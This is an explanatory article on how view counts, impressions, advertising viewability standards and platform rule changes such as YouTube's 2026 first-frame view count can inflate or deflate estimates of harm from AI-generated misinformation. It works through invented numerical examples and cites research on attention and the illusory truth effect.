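# How exposure metrics inflate or deflate estimated harms of AI-generated misinformation

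## What exposure numbers count, and what harm requires

An exposure metric counts how many times a piece of media reached a screen, or how many people it reached. Advertisers and media companies use these counts to price and trade advertising space. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers now also use them to convey how much damage AI-generated misinformation does. In March 2026, for example, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, reported that AI-made videos and satellite images of the war between Iran and the US and Israel had drawn hundreds of millions of views. "AI-generated misinformation" here means false or misleading content made or altered with AI, whatever the intent, whereas "disinformation" implies an intent to deceive.

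An exposure figure measures how many times an item was delivered. Harm comes later, usually after someone has noticed the item, believed it and acted on it. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, count a consequence as substantive only if it is a verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief alone does not meet that test, nor does brief fear or anger. By this standard, a fake can get thousands of views for each person it harms, and its view count can also miss the people who suffer most.

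### What the counts record

An impression is one delivery of an item to a screen or feed, whether or not anyone saw it. Online advertising has the most detailed rules for counting impressions. IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024), a guide from the trade body for online advertising, allows an impression to count only once the video has begun to play. Measurement firms then filter out bots, and some also check that enough of the advertisement was visible for long enough to count as a viewable impression. Not all companies follow the guide. Some count an impression when the web page requests the advertisement from a server, before anything has loaded. Meta and TikTok count one when the advertisement appears on screen, even if the video never starts. IAB also cites a 2022 finding by the measurement firm DoubleVerify that one in four leading connected-TV environments kept playing advertisements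 after the viewer had turned the television off.

Platforms use different rules for what counts as a view, and they change those rules over time, as YouTube did in 2026. A view count therefore means little unless readers know which rule produced it.

Reach is the number of different people, or accounts used as a proxy for people, that received an item at least once. Frequency is the average number of exposures per person reached. Impressions are reach multiplied by frequency, so dividing impressions by frequency gives reach. In practice, reach is hard to establish. IAB notes that one person with two browsers may count as two people, while several people in front of one television may count as a single impression.

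Potential exposure is an even weaker measure. It means that an item was in someone's feed or available to them, with no evidence that they saw it. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) uses this kind of measure. Its data came from the moment of posting or shortly after, too early for likes or retweets, so the study used the author's follower count at that moment as each tweet's exposure and added up these counts for all the tweets in a set. Under that rule, an account with 50,000 followers that posts ten times generates an exposure of 500,000, even if most of the followers never saw the tweets. The sum also leaves out everyone who saw a tweet without following its author.

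Engagement here means likes, shares, replies and similar recorded actions, not absorption in a program or story, as communication scholars often use the word. It is not a sign of belief, since some people share fakes to mock them and others believe a fake without reacting to it. X pays eligible creators whose posts gather many views, likes, shares and comments, according to BBC Verify, so the maker of a fake can profit from high counts even if no one is fooled.

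### From delivery to harm

In an invented case, an AI-made video shows the head of a national water company admitting that the company concealed that its water was contaminated. A platform delivers the video to someone's feed, and it appears on their screen. For harm to follow, that person has to pay attention, understand the claim and believe it, without having believed it already. They then have to be willing and able to act on it, for example by sending threats to the company's staff.

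Research on persuasion has used versions of this chain for decades. The UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm* describes the middle of the chain as three phases: attention to a message, comprehension and acceptance. According to the Communication Initiative, the social psychologist William McGuire divided the process into twelve steps, starting with exposure and attention.

*Measuring Exposure and Attention to Media and Communication* (Neijens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of attention. At the lowest, a person filters incoming material without being aware of doing so. At the second, they give an item just enough attention to tell what it is about. At the third, they work out what it means, and at the fourth, they connect it with things they already know. Someone who flicks past the water video may stay at the lowest level, yet the platform can log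 the same impression for them as for someone who watched it twice and argued about it afterwards.

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) call views and shares incomplete measures of a false story's impact because the people exposed to it are not equally likely to believe it. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, they instead estimate how many users were both exposed to a story and likely to believe it. This receptive audience can differ from the whole audience in its politics as well as its size.

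The account of the last links, from belief to action, comes mostly from research on health campaigns. *Theory*, a National Academies chapter that reviews research on communication and behavior, describes messages as changing what people do by changing what they believe. Campaigners therefore gain little from telling smokers that smoking is harmful, because most smokers already believe it. Likewise, if most people who believe the fake water video had long suspected the company, the video contained nothing new to them. Even people who firmly intend to act may not do so if they lack the skill or meet an obstacle.

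The same chapter contains a good objection to treating existing believers as unaffected. Beliefs vary in strength, and moving someone from "quite likely" to "extremely likely" can be enough to make them act. A message can also bring an old belief to mind at the moment of a decision, an effect called priming. A video that persuades nobody new could therefore still lead existing believers to act. Requiring a new belief is a useful simplification, but it will sometimes understate harm.

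Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reduce the chain from exposure to harm to three questions for fact-checkers. Would believing the claim leave people with a substantively false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause the consequence in question? Are those people able and motivated to act, either now or after encountering similar claims many times?

Fake videos can do harm even when people reject them, because those people can still end up doubting real footage. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told BBC Verify that fake war videos reduce people's trust in verified information and make real evidence much harder to document. To count that harm, an analyst has to measure the belief that nothing can be trusted separately and track its effects.

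### The general formula

In words, the harm from an item is a sum over the groups of people it reached. For each group, take the number of people, multiply by the chance that they paid attention, by the change in belief among those who did, by the chance that a changed belief led to action, and by the severity of the result. Then subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. In symbols:

H = Σ (N × a × Δb × p × s) − H₀

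The sum runs over groups. N is the number of people reached in a group, and a is the share of them who paid attention and understood. Δb is the change in the share of those attentive people who hold the false belief, p is the chance that a person whose belief changed acts on it, and s is the average severity of such an act. H₀ is the harm that would have occurred without the item. Exposure counts supply only N, or the data used to estimate it. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language paper on fake news, describes a precedent for this kind of multiplication, in which Allen and colleagues (2024) combined the effect of vaccine content on people's intentions with the number of views it had on Facebook.

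Subtracting H₀ leaves the marginal effect, which is the difference an AI-made item makes compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison must include the human-made content that would have taken the item's place. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, lists false claims about the Iran war that involve both AI fakes and genuine footage with false captions. In one case, people passed off film of a Russian attack on Kyiv as an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain. Someone ready to believe in such a strike could have found a video of one even if no AI fakes existed.

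The sum has to run over groups because attention and belief are correlated. Neijens and colleagues warn that attention is hard to separate from the knowledge, interest and attitudes a person brings to a message. Suppose the water video reaches two groups of 500,000 people. Among people already worried about their water, 60% pay attention and 10% of those change their minds, or 30,000 people. In the other group, the rates are 20% and 2%, or 2,000 people, for a true total of 32,000. An analyst who first averaged the rates across the groups would use 40% and 6% and estimate 24,000, which is a quarter too low. The estimate would be too high if the people who paid the most attention already believed the claim.

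Adding up the people affected also fails for some harms. A riot requires many people in one place, so 1,200 angry people in one town are more dangerous than the same number scattered across a country.

### An invented example, worked through

Suppose the water video records 10,000,000 views. Every number in the table is made up to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Invented rate | What remains |
|---|---|---|
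| Views recorded | | 10,000,000 views |
| People reached | 2.5 views each | 4,000,000 people |
| Pay attention | 40% | 1,600,000 |
| Believe the claim | 30% | 480,000 |
| Did not believe it before | 25% | 120,000 |
| Act on the belief | 1% | 1,200 |

If 1,200 people act on an AI-made video with ten million views, that is about one act for every 8,300 views. If 900 of them would have acted on a false rumor without any video, the video's marginal effect is 300 acts. Readers can't infer the rate or the marginal effect from a headline of "ten million views."

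The result is also sensitive to errors in the four percentages. If each could be half or double the value in the table, the number of people who act could be anywhere from 75 to 19,200, and an exact view count would not narrow that range.

Exposure counts can also understate harm. The 10,000,000 views cover only the posts that someone found and added up. BBC Verify traced one fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv to more than 300 posts, and copies sent in private messages leave no public count. Suppose copies of the water video on other platforms and in family and neighborhood chats reach another 500,000 people, who take the video more seriously because it comes from someone they know. If 80% pay attention, half of those believe the claim, a quarter of the believers are new to it, and 2% of those act, the uncounted copies produce 1,000 acts, nearly as many as the 4,000,000 people in the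 public count produced.

Dividing views by frequency also hides how unevenly people watched. An average of 2.5 could mean that 3,000,000 people saw the video once and 1,000,000 saw it seven times. The division correctly counts each heavy viewer once, but *Belief in False Information* (2026) reviews studies in which repetition consistently strengthens belief in false information. The estimate may therefore need a higher rate of belief for the million heavy viewers. The table also assigns no effect to the 360,000 people who already believed the claim. If the video strengthened their belief enough for one in a thousand to act, that adds 360 acts.

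Severity can matter more than all of these factors. Suppose 1,199 of the 1,200 people each send an abusive message, with a severity of 1, and the last sets fire to an occupied office, with a severity of 10,000. The total harm is 11,199, and the arson accounts for almost 90% of it. An analyst who multiplied 1,200 acts by the severity of a typical act would get 1,200 and miss most of the harm, even with a more accurate view count.

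### Two directions of error

To inflate estimated harm is to make it higher than the harm that occurred, and to deflate it is to make it lower. An estimate based on exposure tends to come out too high when:

- bots, or screens that nobody is watching, add to the count;
- the same people appear in it several times;
- most of the people reached scrolled past, or did not believe what they saw;
- the believers held the belief already, or could not act on it;
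- other content would have led to the same harm.

It tends to come out too low when:

- copies on other platforms, in private messages or offline go uncounted;
- several people share one screen;
- repetition strengthens a belief, or an item pushes existing believers into action;
- an average conceals a small group that is unusually ready to believe or to act;
- a few acts are far more severe than the rest;
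- people who never believed the fake lose trust in true information.

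## The advertising standard for a viewable impression, and research on attention

Advertisers had a financial reason to find out how many impressions nobody could have seen. CBS News explains in *Why so many Internet ads are never seen* that publishers traditionally charged for display ads, the banners and images on web pages, by the thousand impressions. So an advertiser paid the same for a banner at the foot of a page whether or not the reader scrolled down to it.

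Comscore (2013), an audience measurement firm, examined thousands of campaigns that ran between May 2012 and February 2013 and found that 54% of display ads never came into view. Its test was lenient, counting an ad as visible if half of it was on screen for one second (WAN-IFRA, *Publishers pressured to promise ad viewability*, 2013). Google's *How many ads are actually seen?* (2014) similarly reported that 56.1% of ads on Google's own platforms were not viewable. Although only 43.9% of all the ads were viewable, the average publisher's viewability rate was 50.2%, because a small number of publishers served most of the unseen ads. Applying the average publisher's rate to all the ads would overestimate the number of viewable ones by about a seventh.

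Advertisers reacted quickly. WAN-IFRA reported that ConAgra Foods found that 30% of its display ads were not viewable and asked publishers to keep running its ads until it had the views it had paid for. The American Association of Advertising Agencies told its members that clients should pay only for the measurable and viewable part of a campaign, according to AdExchanger's *Defining Viewability*.

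Some large companies still count delivered ads as impressions. *Amazon drops off-screen ads from impression counts, expects 63% fewer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon counts a display ad on its own store when the ad starts to download to the shopper's device. From January 1, 2027, it will count the ad only when it appears on the screen. Amazon expects its counts for these ads to fall by about 63% on average, and by more for ads lower on the page. Its notice to advertisers doesn't define "appears" in pixels or seconds.

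### The Media Rating Council's rules

The Media Rating Council (MRC) is a US nonprofit whose members include media companies, advertisers and agencies. It writes standards for audience measurement and accredits services that pass an audit. Until March 2014 it advised the industry against buying and selling ads on the basis of viewable impressions. That June, MRC (2014) published its *Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines*. Later documents added rules for phones and for campaigns that combine television with online video.

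| Rule | Share of the ad on screen | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Display ad (2014) | 50% of pixels | 1 continuous second |
| Very large display ad (2014) | 30% of pixels | 1 continuous second |
| Video ad (2014) | 50% of pixels | 2 continuous seconds of play |
| "Sub-second" count for feeds on phones (2016) | 50% of pixels | More than 0.5 seconds, less than 1; not viewable |
| Video across television and online (2019) | 100% of pixels | 2 continuous seconds |

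For an ordinary display ad, the measurement firm starts with a valid delivered impression, meaning one that the user's device registered and that did not come from a bot. At least half of the ad's pixels must then be in the visible part of the browser window, in the tab the user has in front, for one continuous second. The firm normally checks every tenth of a second, so the ad needs ten positive checks in a row. An ad that appears for 0.8 seconds, leaves the screen and returns for another 0.8 seconds fails. An ad that passes counts once per session, even if the user scrolls away and comes back.

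A video ad must play for two continuous seconds, which can come from any part of the ad, and the sound can be off. Display ads of at least 242,500 pixels (970 by 250, for example) can pass with 30% of their pixels showing because their size makes the usual threshold hard to meet. The Council also accepts a genuine click in place of the pixel and time tests, but not a mouse passing over the ad.

These rules were for desktop browsers. In 2014 the industry generally assumed that people could see any ad served inside a phone app. Mobile guidelines replaced that assumption in June 2016, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising. The guidelines kept the desktop thresholds but left out the exception for large ads. For news feeds, they added a count of display ads with half their pixels on screen for more than half a second but less than one second. Measurement firms report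 these "sub-second" impressions separately, and the Council does not class them as viewable.

The 2019 standard came from an attempt to add television and online audiences together. Television ads normally fill the screen, so *Cross-Media Audience Measurement Standards* (MRC, 2019) required 100% of a video's pixels to be on screen for two continuous seconds before an impression could count in any combined figure. Before deciding, the Council asked the industry how a 100% rule would change existing counts. Seven organizations sent data, including recall surveys, eye-tracking studies and records of more than 3 billion impressions. Outside news feeds, the stricter rule would have removed an average of 3% to 9% of viewable impressions. In scrolling feeds on phones, it would have removed as many as 25% to 40% on certain platforms.

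The Council considered those losses large enough to justify keeping the 50% rule when online video is reported on its own. Advertisers had used models to attribute purchases or other responses to some of the exposures that the stricter rule would have discarded. An analyst can therefore get quite different viewable counts for the same viewing of the same ads, depending on which of the two official rules they apply.

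The 2019 standard also introduced duration weighting, which gives an ad partial credit according to how much of it was viewable. If an ad lasts L seconds and is viewable for dᵢ seconds in impression i, the weighted count is:

W = Σ (dᵢ / L)

If a thousand viewable impressions of a 30-second ad average 6 seconds in view, they count as 200 weighted impressions. Since January 2021, the standard has required the weighted count as well as the unweighted one.

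Duration weighting would be a poor way to measure exposure to misinformation. Someone who watches all of a ten-second fake would count as 1, while someone who watches one minute of a ten-minute video would count as 0.1, even if that minute contained the same false claim three times. The Council does not allow duration weighting for content other than ads, and it warns that the weighted count does not measure an ad's effectiveness.

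### An opportunity to be seen

Industry officials describe a viewable impression as only an opportunity to see an ad. Sherrill Mane, then head of research at the IAB, told AdExchanger that "viewability has nothing to do with how well an ad works." MRC adds in its 2019 standard that an ad can meet the viewable conditions with no user present, for example when a video plays automatically.

The thresholds also have little research behind them. PPC Land reports the criticism that 50% for one second was based on what measurement firms could reliably detect in 2014, not on evidence about what makes advertising work. GroupM, a large buyer of advertising, set stricter rules that year. It required the whole of a display ad to be in view, and it counted a video ad placed before other content only if the user had started it, the sound was on and half of it had played. Measurement firms applying the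 same rule did not always agree. A December 2014 IAB paper cited differences of 30% to 40% between them, although George Ivie, the Council's chief executive, told AdExchanger that the gaps later narrowed.

IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) deal with the next step, which is whether a person saw or heard the ad, and how deeply. They cover several kinds of evidence:

- signals from devices, such as time on screen, scrolling and clicks;
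- cameras that follow people's eyes or read their facial expressions;
- heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity;
- surveys and panels, which can record what people remember.

Eye tracking and brain recordings need special equipment, so companies generally use them on small groups. They then build models that predict attention across a whole campaign from device signals alone. The guidelines do not rank these methods but warn that they can lead to different conclusions.

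To comply, an attention measure must start from viewable impressions, exclude bots and include some indication that a person was present. A company can also report attention to ads that were on screen too briefly to be viewable, but must present those results separately as diagnostic. The new measures therefore still depend on the 2014 thresholds, which PPC Land found unchanged in November 2026.

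IAB and MRC say in these guidelines that attention alone should not be used to measure outcomes, and they encourage companies to study whether more attention has diminishing or even negative effects. Both are plausible for misinformation. For example, a person who studies a fake video for a minute may notice that the speaker's lips don't match the words, which someone who only glances at it could miss.

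### Why posts need not meet the standard

The Council's rules apply to measurement services that want accreditation or want to tell advertisers their figures comply, not to the view count shown under a post. Accreditation is voluntary, and IAB notes that many platforms do not have it. A social platform can sell ads on viewable impressions and still count views of ordinary posts however it chooses, as YouTube did when it began counting views from the first frame in 2026.

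The 2019 standard's test of 100% of pixels in view for two seconds applies to ordinary video content only when a company wants to include that content in a compliant cross-media audience figure. The attention guidelines exclude editorial content measured without advertising around it. An AI-made video posted by an anonymous account can therefore collect millions of views without any outside standard for how they are counted.

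Platforms' rules for counting impressions differ even for ads, where they have paying customers to satisfy. IAB reports that Meta counts one impression if a user scrolls past an ad and straight back to it, but two if the ad is on the user's screen at two different times in a day. On YouTube, an ad in the feed counts when the viewer sees its thumbnail, but an ad in Shorts, the platform's short-video feed, counts when it starts to play.

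The advertising figures do not supply a single discount for converting a platform's views into viewable ones. Amazon's 63% comes largely from ads that load below the part of the page a shopper sees. A platform that counts a post only when it appears on screen has already excluded such impressions. Comscore's 54% describes web advertising in 2012 and 2013. The Council's 25% to 40% compares two rules, using only ads that had already passed the looser one. Applying any of these percentages to the view count of a fake war video would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

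### Self-reports and time on screen

Asking people what they saw avoids relying on platform counts but can overstate exposure. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), the political scientist Markus Prior compared survey reports of watching US network news with audience estimates from Nielsen, the ratings company, which do not depend on self-reports. The surveys exaggerated the audience by a factor of three on average, and by as much as eight in some demographic groups.

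In *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure* (2009), Prior used survey experiments to find out why people overreport how much news they watch. People remembered their viewing poorly and estimated it with bad rules of thumb, such as inferring how often they watched from how interested they were in the news. Wanting to look well informed was not the main reason.

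A survey in which half the public claims to have seen a deepfake may contain the same kind of overreporting. Because some people overreport more than others, surveys can also produce a false link between exposure and belief. Someone who believed a fake may remember it better than someone who dismissed it, which would make the fake look more persuasive than it was.

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording behavior in a simulated feed. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes software that Ziv Epstein and Hause Lin built to do this. Many survey experiments show posts one at a time, which forces participants to attend to each one. Yourfeed lets participants scroll and records dwell time, which is how long each post is viewable. In a June 2022 pilot with 876 participants recruited online, people spent the most time on the post at the top of the feed and the least on the one at the bottom. Two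 impressions of the same fake can therefore represent different amounts of attention because one user saw it near the start of a session and another saw it after a hundred other posts.

*Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* (2022), by Epstein and colleagues, used the same software to compare how long people looked at posts with how they reacted to them. Each participant scrolled through 120 real, recent posts and could like or share any of them, though other participants did not see these choices. People dwelled longer on sensational posts than on credible ones, but credibility counted for more when they decided what to like or share. If that pattern holds on real platforms, likes and shares will understate how much attention sensational misinformation gets. An analyst who replaced view counts with engagement to avoid overestimating attention could therefore underestimate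 it.

Dwell time is still an indirect measure of attention. The software calculates a post's dwell time from how much of the post is visible in the window. Two or more posts are often fully visible at once, as on the platforms it imitates, and the software cannot measure which one the participant is reading. Eye tracking can measure this, but the equipment makes it harder to study many people in their normal surroundings.

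People come across much of the news they see on social platforms while looking for something else. *Processing news on social media* (Matthes, Nanz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-level model of this incidental exposure. Users first scan a post passively, then process it deliberately if it seems relevant to them. The model predicts that most learning comes from the second level, which would support counting only longer views as exposure. But a brief view could still matter if it made the claim easier to believe the next time the user saw it.

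### Whether brief exposures can still do harm

People tend to believe a statement more when it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave an early demonstration in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*. Students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for the others.

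The effect also applies to fabricated news. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed participants real examples of fake headlines formatted as Facebook posts. A single earlier exposure made a headline seem more accurate, in the same session and a week later. This happened even with headlines that carried a fact-checking warning or went against the participant's politics. Repetition did not make completely implausible statements, such as a claim that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

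Each further repetition tends to make a statement seem truer by a smaller amount. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* and found the largest increase at the second encounter. Someone who sees a fake seven times is therefore probably affected more than someone who sees it once, but less than seven times as much. Multiplying total views by a fixed effect per view would overstate harm among people who see the fake many times.

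Repetition seems to increase belief even without careful thought, which may actually weaken the effect. Hawkins and Hoch (1992), in *Low-Involvement Learning*, found that repetition increased belief more when people had first processed claims without evaluating them. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, asked some participants to judge whether claims were true the first time they saw them. This protected them from later believing repeated falsehoods, provided they already knew the right answer. A user scrolling half-interested through a feed is probably more like the participants who did not evaluate the claims.

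In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024), Ly, Bernstein and Newman gave some participants a second task as they read claims, such as counting the vowels in one word of each claim. Repetition influenced these participants' beliefs less than it influenced those of participants with no second task. People who are only partly paying attention may therefore still be affected by a claim, but probably less than people who read it normally.

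These experiments also gave participants time to read each statement, so they do not show what happens when a post crosses a phone screen in half a second. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a person could read perhaps two words of a headline in that time, although they might recognize a face or an explosion. There is good evidence that a short, uncritical reading can make a claim more believable later, but much weaker evidence that a glimpse too short to take in the claim can do the same.

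The difference could greatly change the estimate for the invented water video from the previous section. The table there had 120,000 new believers, none of them among the 2,400,000 people who paid no attention. Suppose many of those inattentive people caught the claim in passing and came across it again later, and 1% of the 2,400,000 came to believe it as a result. That would add 24,000 believers and raise the original estimate by a fifth. At 5%, the number of new believers would double.

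Nobody has measured that percentage for brief views of AI-made fakes in a real feed. Until someone does, an analyst with viewing-time data can report the shortest views separately, as the 2016 mobile guidelines do for feed ads, and calculate harm both with and without them.

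## YouTube's 2026 change to the meaning of a view

On August 24, 2026, YouTube began counting a view as soon as a video's first frame plays. The rule covers long videos, live streams, podcasts and Shorts, including those that autoplay. Previously, a long video had to play for a minimum time to count as a view. YouTube kept the stricter count as "engaged views" but shows it only in the channel owner's private statistics. Public view counts therefore began to rise faster that day, even if people watched no more than before.

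Five days before the change, YouTube (2026) explained which events count. If a video's thumbnail appears on the home page and the user ignores it, YouTube records only a thumbnail impression. If the user rests the pointer on the thumbnail long enough for the video to start, YouTube records a view. If the video then keeps playing for an unspecified number of seconds, the view also counts as an engaged view. A user who clicks the thumbnail and starts to watch produces a view and an engaged view at once. An engaged view does not require a like, share or comment.

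YouTube had already made this change for Shorts on March 31, 2025. The change made Shorts consistent with TikTok and Instagram Reels, which count plays and replays, according to PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* (2026). PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) reports that YouTube said it extended the rule because creators found having several definitions confusing and wanted to know their true exposure.

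The technology commentator Lauren Weinstein (2026), in *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts*, called the new public numbers "essentially a fake" and predicted that they would encourage more "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content. YouTube's payments to creators still depend on the stricter counts, so they give creators no new reason to make it. But a sponsor that sets its fees by public views could pay more for the same audience.

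### The 30-second rule that YouTube never published

Many articles give the old minimum watch time for long videos as 30 seconds, and Social Media Today states it as fact. But in Digiday's *How YouTube, Facebook and other platforms count video views*, a YouTube spokesperson said the company did not disclose how it counted ordinary views, because spammers could use the information to cheat.

The 30-second threshold comes from advertising. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* describes "TrueView views", which advertisers pay for. YouTube counts one if someone watches 30 seconds of a skippable ad, watches all of a skippable ad that lasts 11 to 30 seconds, or interacts with the ad. TrueView views are separate from the public view count.

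Some ad plays, however, add to the public counter. According to the same help page, an ad in the Shorts feed adds a public view as soon as it starts, and unskippable ads add public views but never billable ones. Someone who pays to promote a fake video can therefore raise its public view count, and the public cannot tell which views the promoter bought. PPC Land notes that YouTube has since changed how it counts ad views without describing the new method.

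### How much the new rule adds

Agentio, a company that arranges sponsorships for video creators, compared public and engaged views on more than 75,000 videos published since June 1, 2026. Agentio's *One Week Later* covers views after the change and lists 549 million public views and 330 million engaged views. About 40% of the public views were not engaged, and the public count was about two-thirds higher than the engaged count. Tubefilter's *YouTube's new public viewcounts over-report actual engagement by 40%* (2026) uses the first figure in its title where the second belongs.

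Most of the gap came from videos that played automatically on the home page, in recommendations or as the next video in line. These produced 38% of public views, and only a fifth of those views became engaged views. On the page that opens when someone clicks on a video, 85% of views became engaged views. YouTube's definition implies a higher share, since a click to watch is supposed to count as engaged. YouTube may be discarding clicks when the viewer leaves almost immediately.

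Agentio's data also help resolve a contradiction that PPC Land found in YouTube's documents. According to one help page, engaged views and views were the same for long videos. If that were still true, Agentio's two totals would have been nearly identical, because the Shorts feed supplied at most about 1% of the views.

Agentio prices its sponsorships on engaged views, so it benefits if sponsors distrust public view counts. Its sample consists of creators who work with sponsors, and an anonymous account that posts fake war footage could have a very different ratio. Within the sample, the engaged share ranged from 46% for technology videos to 63% for education videos. It was 67% for channels averaging more than 300,000 views per video and 54% for those averaging under 50,000. Multiplying a fake video's public views by 0.6 would not give a reliable estimate of its engaged views.

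Some of the extra views may still be real exposure. *The Last Honest Engagement Rate* (2026), published by the data company CreatorDB days before the change, compared Shorts with long videos from the same 397 channels. YouTube was already counting Shorts views from the first frame. In the median channel, Shorts still earned 98% as many likes per view as long videos, but only 31% as many comments. CreatorDB concludes that first-frame views are shallower but not fake. The evidence for this is weak, because people may be quicker to like short videos, which would hide many empty views.

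### The rules on other platforms

Facebook used to count a view of an ordinary video after three seconds. Social Media Today reports that Meta dropped this minimum when it reclassified almost all Facebook videos as reels. Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) defines a video view as one play, and a view of a photo or text post as one appearance on a screen. Someone who sees the same AI-made photo three times in a day adds three views, whereas Facebook's earlier metric recorded one impression.

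Meta's developer guide *Instagram Media Insights* similarly defines views as the number of times Instagram has played an item. It gives no minimum time, although a now-retired Instagram metric required one millisecond of playback.

TikTok has disclosed less about how it counts views. Its *Research API Codebook*, which explains the data that approved researchers can download, defines the view count only as "the total number of views." TikTok also declined in 2020 to explain its counting rule to the trade publication Tubefilter. Tubefilter's *Chipotle Says Its #Boorito TikTok Campaign Got 3.9 Billion Views* (2020) describes a screenshot of TikTok's measurement guide that equates views with the number of times a video starts.

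The view count shown with a post on X includes views of the post even if a video in it doesn't play. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views the post adds to the total, including its author, and someone who views it on both a computer and a phone counts twice. Views of the post embedded in other websites are not counted.

| Platform | What adds a public view | Minimum time | Repeat views | Author's own views | Views or people |
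|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | A video starts | None | Count | No published rule found in its definitions | Views |
| TikTok | Apparently, a video starts | Not disclosed | Count, according to press reports | Not specified | Views |
| Facebook | A video starts, or a photo or text post appears on screen | None stated | Count | Not specified | Views |
| Instagram | A video starts, or a photo appears on screen | None stated | Count | Not specified | Views |
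| X | A logged-in user views the post | None stated | Count | Count | Views |

None of these public numbers is a count of people. Some platforms give account owners a separate estimate of reach, but it is not always comparable with the view count. Instagram includes an account in a reel's reach if the reel appeared on its screen, whether or not it played, so dividing plays by reach would understate how often each account saw the reel. YouTube's private reach estimate allows for several people sharing a television. In an example that PPC Land cites, three people watching together add one to the view count but three to the reach.

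Platforms use stricter counts when they pay creators. YouTube bases payments for Shorts on engaged views. TikTok's payments depend on "qualified views". According to TikTok's definition in Shortimize's *Qualified views vs total views*, these must come from different users and last at least five seconds, and they exclude fraudulent and paid views.

### One fake video under four rules

Suppose a fake video starts playing 1,000,000 times. Of those plays, 450,000 last at least two seconds, 300,000 at least three, and 60,000 at least 30. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the whole video is on screen during every play and that the platform discards no plays.

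| Rule | Where it applies or applied | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| First frame | YouTube since August 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Two seconds, half the video on screen | Twitter's earlier rule for videos | 450,000 |
| Three seconds | Facebook's earlier rule | 300,000 |
| Thirty seconds | Google's billing rule for long skippable ads, not a known rule for ordinary videos | 60,000 |

The highest total is almost 17 times the lowest, for the same video and the same audience. The public number on X could be even higher. If the post containing the video appeared on screen 1,400,000 times but the video started only 1,000,000 times, X would show 1,400,000 views. The larger totals could also overstate the number of people reached, since 700,000 accounts could produce 1,000,000 starts if some of them let the video loop.

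These figures aren't enough to calculate YouTube's engaged count, because the time threshold is secret and clicks also count. Agentio's average of 60% would give 600,000, which is more than the number of plays that lasted two seconds. That estimate could be right only if many people clicked on the video and left immediately.

A longer minimum watch time is not always a better measure of exposure to a false claim. An analyst needs to know when the claim appears as well as how long people watched. If the fake shows an explosion under the caption "Tel Aviv tonight", viewers may understand it in two seconds, and the 30-second total would leave out most of those who did. If the false claim comes 20 seconds into a speech, between 60,000 and 300,000 plays reached it, and the first-frame total is at least three times too high.

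### False trends and sums of unlike events

The change can make AI videos look as if they are spreading faster when they are not. Suppose AI-made videos on YouTube start playing 100 million times every month, and 60% of those starts count as views under the old rule and all of them under the new one. A researcher who adds up each month's new views would record 60 million for July, about 70 million for August (23 days under the old rule and eight under the new one), and 100 million for September. Recorded views would rise by two-thirds in two months, although nobody had watched any more AI video.

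YouTube did not recalculate old counts, and PPC Land points out that nothing in the data marks the break. A video uploaded in June 2026 has a single total that combines views counted under both rules. Sprout Social's *YouTube Public View Count Update* (2026) tells customers that the company's reports take the new numbers directly from YouTube and may show a noticeable change in trends. Other platforms' data have breaks on different dates. Brandwatch's *Facebook Views metric changes in Measure* (2025) says the company's software replaced Facebook impressions with views on November 13, 2025.

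Researchers could avoid the problem by using engaged views throughout, but they would need the channel owner to share them, and people who post fakes have little reason to do so. A more practical check is to track ordinary videos over the same dates. If their views jump by the same proportion as those of the AI videos, the new rule probably explains both jumps. This check is less reliable if AI videos get more of their plays from feeds, where Agentio found that few views were engaged. The AI videos' counts would then rise more than those of ordinary videos even if viewing hadn't changed.

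Adding views across platforms creates another kind of error, because platforms define a view differently. Suppose the invented fake has 1,000,000 views on YouTube, 1,400,000 on X and 300,000 in an older Facebook dataset. A total of 2.7 million views would combine video starts on YouTube, appearances of a post on X and plays of at least three seconds on Facebook.

The same views can also be counted several times. X tells developers that a video's own view count combines all the posts that contain it. If ten posts share one uploaded video with 2 million views, each post's data will show 2 million for the video, and adding them up gives 20 million. The risk is greatest for fakes that appear in hundreds of posts, such as the Tel Aviv missile video that BBC Verify traced. Instagram's developer data pose a similar risk because they include a count of "crossposted" views that already combines plays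 on Instagram and Facebook.

### Repeated views, automated views and broken counters

YouTube tries to remove views that do not come from people. It also discards what it calls low-quality playbacks, such as one person streaming the same video in several browser tabs. Because YouTube periodically audits old views and removes those it finds fraudulent, a fake video's view count in the first days may include automated views that are later removed. News reports may have already quoted the earlier count by then.

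Large corrections to view counts can be hard to interpret. In December 2012, about two billion views vanished from the YouTube channels of three record labels. According to PPC Land, the Daily Dot attributed the drop to a crackdown on artificial views, while Billboard attributed most of it to YouTube no longer counting videos that the labels had removed from their channels. Nobody has reconciled the two explanations.

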